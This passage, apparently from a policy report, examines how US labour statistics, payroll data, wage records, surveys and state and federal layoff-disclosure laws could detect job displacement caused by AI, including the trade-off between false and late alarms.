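| 6 months | 14% lower | 3% lower |
| 1 year | 26% lower | 5% lower |
| 2 years | 46% lower | 9% lower |

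Neither case would add to layoff counts. New unemployment claims would barely change, because people who quit or retire generally cannot claim benefits. Continuing claims should rise as people already claiming take longer to find work, but that happens in any weak labour market.

Payroll records would do better. The within-firm comparison of young workers can detect a gap of about 9 log points. If a complete hiring freeze affected only exposed jobs, the gap would exceed that size in the fourth month. With the 20% cut in hiring, it would take almost two years, and the release delay would add at least six weeks.

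Hires are a faster signal than employment, because the 20% cut appears in full in the first month. But they are harder to interpret, because US hiring rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of AI exposure. An alarm based on hires alone would already have gone off. Anthropic's estimate from the household survey separated exposed from unexposed jobs, but even with more than three years of data it could reliably detect a fall in hiring only if the fall was around 20% or more.

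Automation could realistically reduce employment through a slow decline in hiring, as the Danish central bank found at small firms that adopted AI early.

A hiring freeze across the whole economy would reduce employment more slowly than the calculation implies, because people rarely quit when they have nowhere else to go. If the share leaving each year dropped from 30% to 15%, a complete freeze would reduce employment by 14% in a year instead of 26%. It would also affect exposed and less exposed jobs alike, so the gap between them would give little sign of it.

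### Do young workers lead the rest?

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls its payroll dashboard "Canaries" because it expects some groups of workers to show the effects of AI before others. The lab argues that these groups can serve as a leading indicator for the wider economy, since AI's effect on a worker depends on occupation and experience. Young workers are the obvious candidates because they depend most on new hiring.

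By mid-2026, the rest of the workforce had not shown the same pattern as young workers. In the payroll records, 43 months after ChatGPT's release, employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations differed by about 3 percentage points or less for every age group over 30. Older workers may be affected later, or whatever is affecting young workers may never reach them. The length of any lag is unknown, so the small gap among older workers cannot yet show which explanation is right.

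A gap that spreads to people in their late twenties would be weak evidence, because the smaller groups of young people hired since 2022 are now reaching that age. The lab's October 2026 update reports muted signs of a similar pattern up to age 34. Ageing explains those signs less well, since most people in their early thirties started their careers before ChatGPT. A gap among 45-year-olds would be much stronger evidence.

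Setbacks for young workers have also been a poor warning sign of AI specifically. On Meng and Chen's measure, young workers in exposed industries fell about as far behind after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 as they did after 2022. A warning system based on that measure would have been triggered twice before generative AI existed, although older workers lost jobs in those recessions too.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish results suggest a different order, in which workers' tasks change before their pay and hours do. If this holds generally, even young workers' employment is a late signal, and only surveys of what people do at work would detect the earliest stage.

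Changes in tasks are common, though, and usually don't lead to job losses. A teacher who now spends an hour a week checking for AI-written homework is not about to lose her job. Warnings based on task changes would therefore come early but often be false. Task surveys look more useful for explaining a fall in hiring than for predicting one.

In the abrupt course, young workers might not be affected first. If AI could do the work of experienced staff, employers would save more by replacing them than by hiring fewer trainees.

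### Thresholds and false alarms

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) sets explicit thresholds for signs of transformation, which it describes as economic change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The tracker follows 12 US indicators, including productivity growth, interest rates, electricity generation and the capital share (the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers). The lab classifies each one in three steps:

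1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, allowing for the way ups and downs persist.
2. It simulates a range of values that the indicator could have taken after 2019 if the trend had stopped at its 2010 level.
3. It compares the latest one-year average with that range. A value at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence.

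In the update of 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. In its May figures, three indicators had shown mild evidence and seven had been neutral.

Six of the 12 indicators reach the 80th percentile, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance if nothing unusual were happening (12 × 0.2). Some of the excess may come from older trends, because the lab deliberately holds the trend flat from 2010, so an indicator that was already rising before generative AI can count as evidence by continuing to rise. This applies to both "strong" indicators, the capital share and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets.

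With so many indicators, some false alarms are likely. If the 12 were independent, the chance that at least one would reach the 95th percentile by luck is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

In reality they overlap, so the chance is probably lower.

The tracker is also not an early warning system. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators, and none of the 12 measures counts jobs or hires. The tracker also averages over a year, which slows it further. If labour productivity growth jumped from 2% to 8% a year, the one-year average would be only 3.5% after three months. The lab's payroll dashboard is faster, but it shows trends without setting thresholds.

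Whether to set a sensitive threshold depends on how much harm false and late alarms would do. A false alarm could lead a government to retrain people for the wrong jobs, or put students off a career that has a future. A late alarm leaves displaced workers without help and benefit offices with little time to prepare. Those offices have little spare capacity. Evermore and Raderman (2026) report in *The case for enhanced wage records* that the federal funding that state unemployment agencies plan around has fallen by a third since the mid-2000s, after inflation.

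An invented example shows how the two costs trade off. Suppose that a wave of displacement starts in 10 years out of every 100. An alarm catches 8 of those 10, and also goes off by mistake in 18 of the other 90 years. Only 8 of its 26 alarms, or 31%, are real. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if:

chance that it is real > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a late response)

If a late response does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the government should act when the probability that an alarm is real exceeds 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. It should therefore act on every alarm, although more than two-thirds of them are false. If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, and the government should wait for better evidence.

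The cost of a false alarm also depends on the response. An extra survey costs little, so a weak signal could justify it, while a large retraining programme should require several signals from sources with different weaknesses. The share of announced US layoffs attributed to AI would be a bad trigger for either, because it varies widely from month to month.

### Adding occupation to US wage records

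A count of hires by occupation would be the most useful addition for detecting a hiring freeze, but no US source provides one for the whole workforce. If employers added each worker's occupation to the wage reports they already file, researchers could see how many young accounts clerks were hired in a state each quarter, and would not have to score whole industries, as Tucker did.

Some states already collect this information. Alaska has recorded occupations since the 1980s, originally to train residents for oil and gas jobs. The America First Policy Institute's *Modernizing Employment Data Act* (2026), a model state law, estimates that about half of the states collect some additional fields, such as occupation, hours or work location, though unevenly. Evermore and Raderman heard from officials in 16 states listed as adopters, and six of those states collected less than the list suggested,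 or nothing extra.

The records can also be wrong. Employers sometimes put all their staff under one occupation code, so a hospital might list its nurses and cleaners as doctors. A study would then give the cleaners the exposure score for doctors. Some states are considering asking for job titles instead, which software could convert into codes.

Progress in 2026 was uneven:

- Indiana published technical specifications and guidance for employers in November, according to WBIW's *Enhanced wage reporting update* (2026).
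- Texas proposed adding details such as work county, remote work and full-time or part-time status, and took comments until 7 September. Thomas & Company's *Industry News & Updates* (2026) reports that a similar plan in California has stalled over cost and administration.
- Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too* calls for stable federal funding and common standards, because separate state formats would burden national employers and might not be compatible.

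A state that starts recording workers' occupations in 2027 will have no occupation data from before ChatGPT, so its records cannot establish what happened to young workers after 2022. They could still show a later acceleration in job displacement, but the new fields would not record AI use, and independent contractors would still be missing.

### Recording who uses AI

Linking adoption surveys to employment records would let American researchers compare employers that use AI with those that don't, as the Danish teams did. According to Beech, the Census Bureau had not made that link by August 2026. With it, researchers could see whether adopters hire fewer people, but without occupations in the wage records they couldn't see which jobs adopters had stopped filling.

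The federal government plans to coordinate this work but has not finished doing so. According to a June 2026 review by the Economic Innovation Group, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and two bills in Congress would create an AI Workforce Research Hub. The review also notes that the 2025 Annual Integrated Economic Survey is due to ask firms how much they spend on AI, which would show how intensively they use it, as a yes-or-no question cannot. By mid-2026, though, the newest published data from that survey were for 2023, so the answers will come too late for an early warning.

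Household surveys have a similar gap. The CPS has no questions about AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes adding three monthly questions, including whether people use generative AI for work and how often. Because the survey returns to the same households, researchers could check whether people who used AI in January were more likely to be out of work a year later, without relying on exposure scores to guess who uses AI. The sample would still be small, and people who had never found a job would have no AI use at work to report.

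The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of US workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work. According to FedScoop (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to ask about AI in its American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027. Both surveys could help reveal changes in work that don't affect employment, which are the changes Humlum and Vestergaard would look for first.

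The wording of new questions should stay fixed, because a change in wording could look like a change in the economy. Bick and colleagues used the pattern in European data to predict that 34% of US firms would report using AI for any purpose, but the Census Bureau measured 17% with its new question. The European survey lists eight specific technologies, while the American one asks a single general question. A warning threshold of 25% would therefore be crossed with one questionnaire but not the other.

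Firms' own estimates of AI's effects may become less useful over time. The Economic Innovation Group expects executives to find it harder to separate AI's effects from those of other changes they make around it. If so, their estimates would be least reliable after years of reorganisation, when the effects on jobs might be largest.

### Requiring employers to report AI layoffs

Disclosure rules are meant to close another gap, since employers do not have to say when AI is the reason for a layoff. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. Beech points out that these notices go to state and local governments, not the federal government, and leave out remote workers, contractors and smaller employers.

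In 2025, New York began asking employers whether AI was a reason for their layoffs. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no employer had cited it a year later. Over the first 11 months of 2026, employers across the United States publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts. Some of those cuts may have fallen outside New York or below its reporting threshold, but the contrast suggests that companies answer differently on an official form than in an announcement to investors. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A Connecticut rule that took effect in October 2026 also covers layoffs linked to AI.

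California's law, SB 951, asks for much more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), it applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". Employers must then report:

- how many jobs they are cutting, and in which occupations and places
- which tasks the technology will take over
- what type of system it is

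The state will publish a summary every quarter. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, but the enacted text does not include that date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

The notices would help most in the abrupt scenario. They would arrive 60 days before the layoffs and, unlike the weekly national count of unemployment claims, would name the occupations. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), the amendment leaves the size thresholds unchanged. The act covers workplaces with at least 75 people that lay off 50 or more within 30 days, so an employer that let 40 people go every two months would not have to report. Many firms of the size that accounted for the Danish shortfall would fall below California's threshold.

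If automation came gradually, the law would give almost no warning. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) reproduces, would have made employers notify the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, or face a penalty of up to $500 a day. Legislators removed that duty and instead required the state to report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The report may include recommendations for a public notice requirement. The enacted law defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as permanently ending recruitment for an occupation or position, so a notice rule based on that definition would cover a complete, permanent freeze but not a 20% cut in hiring.

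A federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would go further by requiring large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on layoffs due to AI and on AI-related hiring, retraining and unfilled positions, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in November 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026, but neither is law.

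Counting unfilled positions would measure the hiring freeze directly, but employers would have to judge why a post stayed empty, which executives can rarely do reliably. Wage records that include occupation would avoid this problem because employers would report only whom they hired and for what job. Researchers would then look for the cause.
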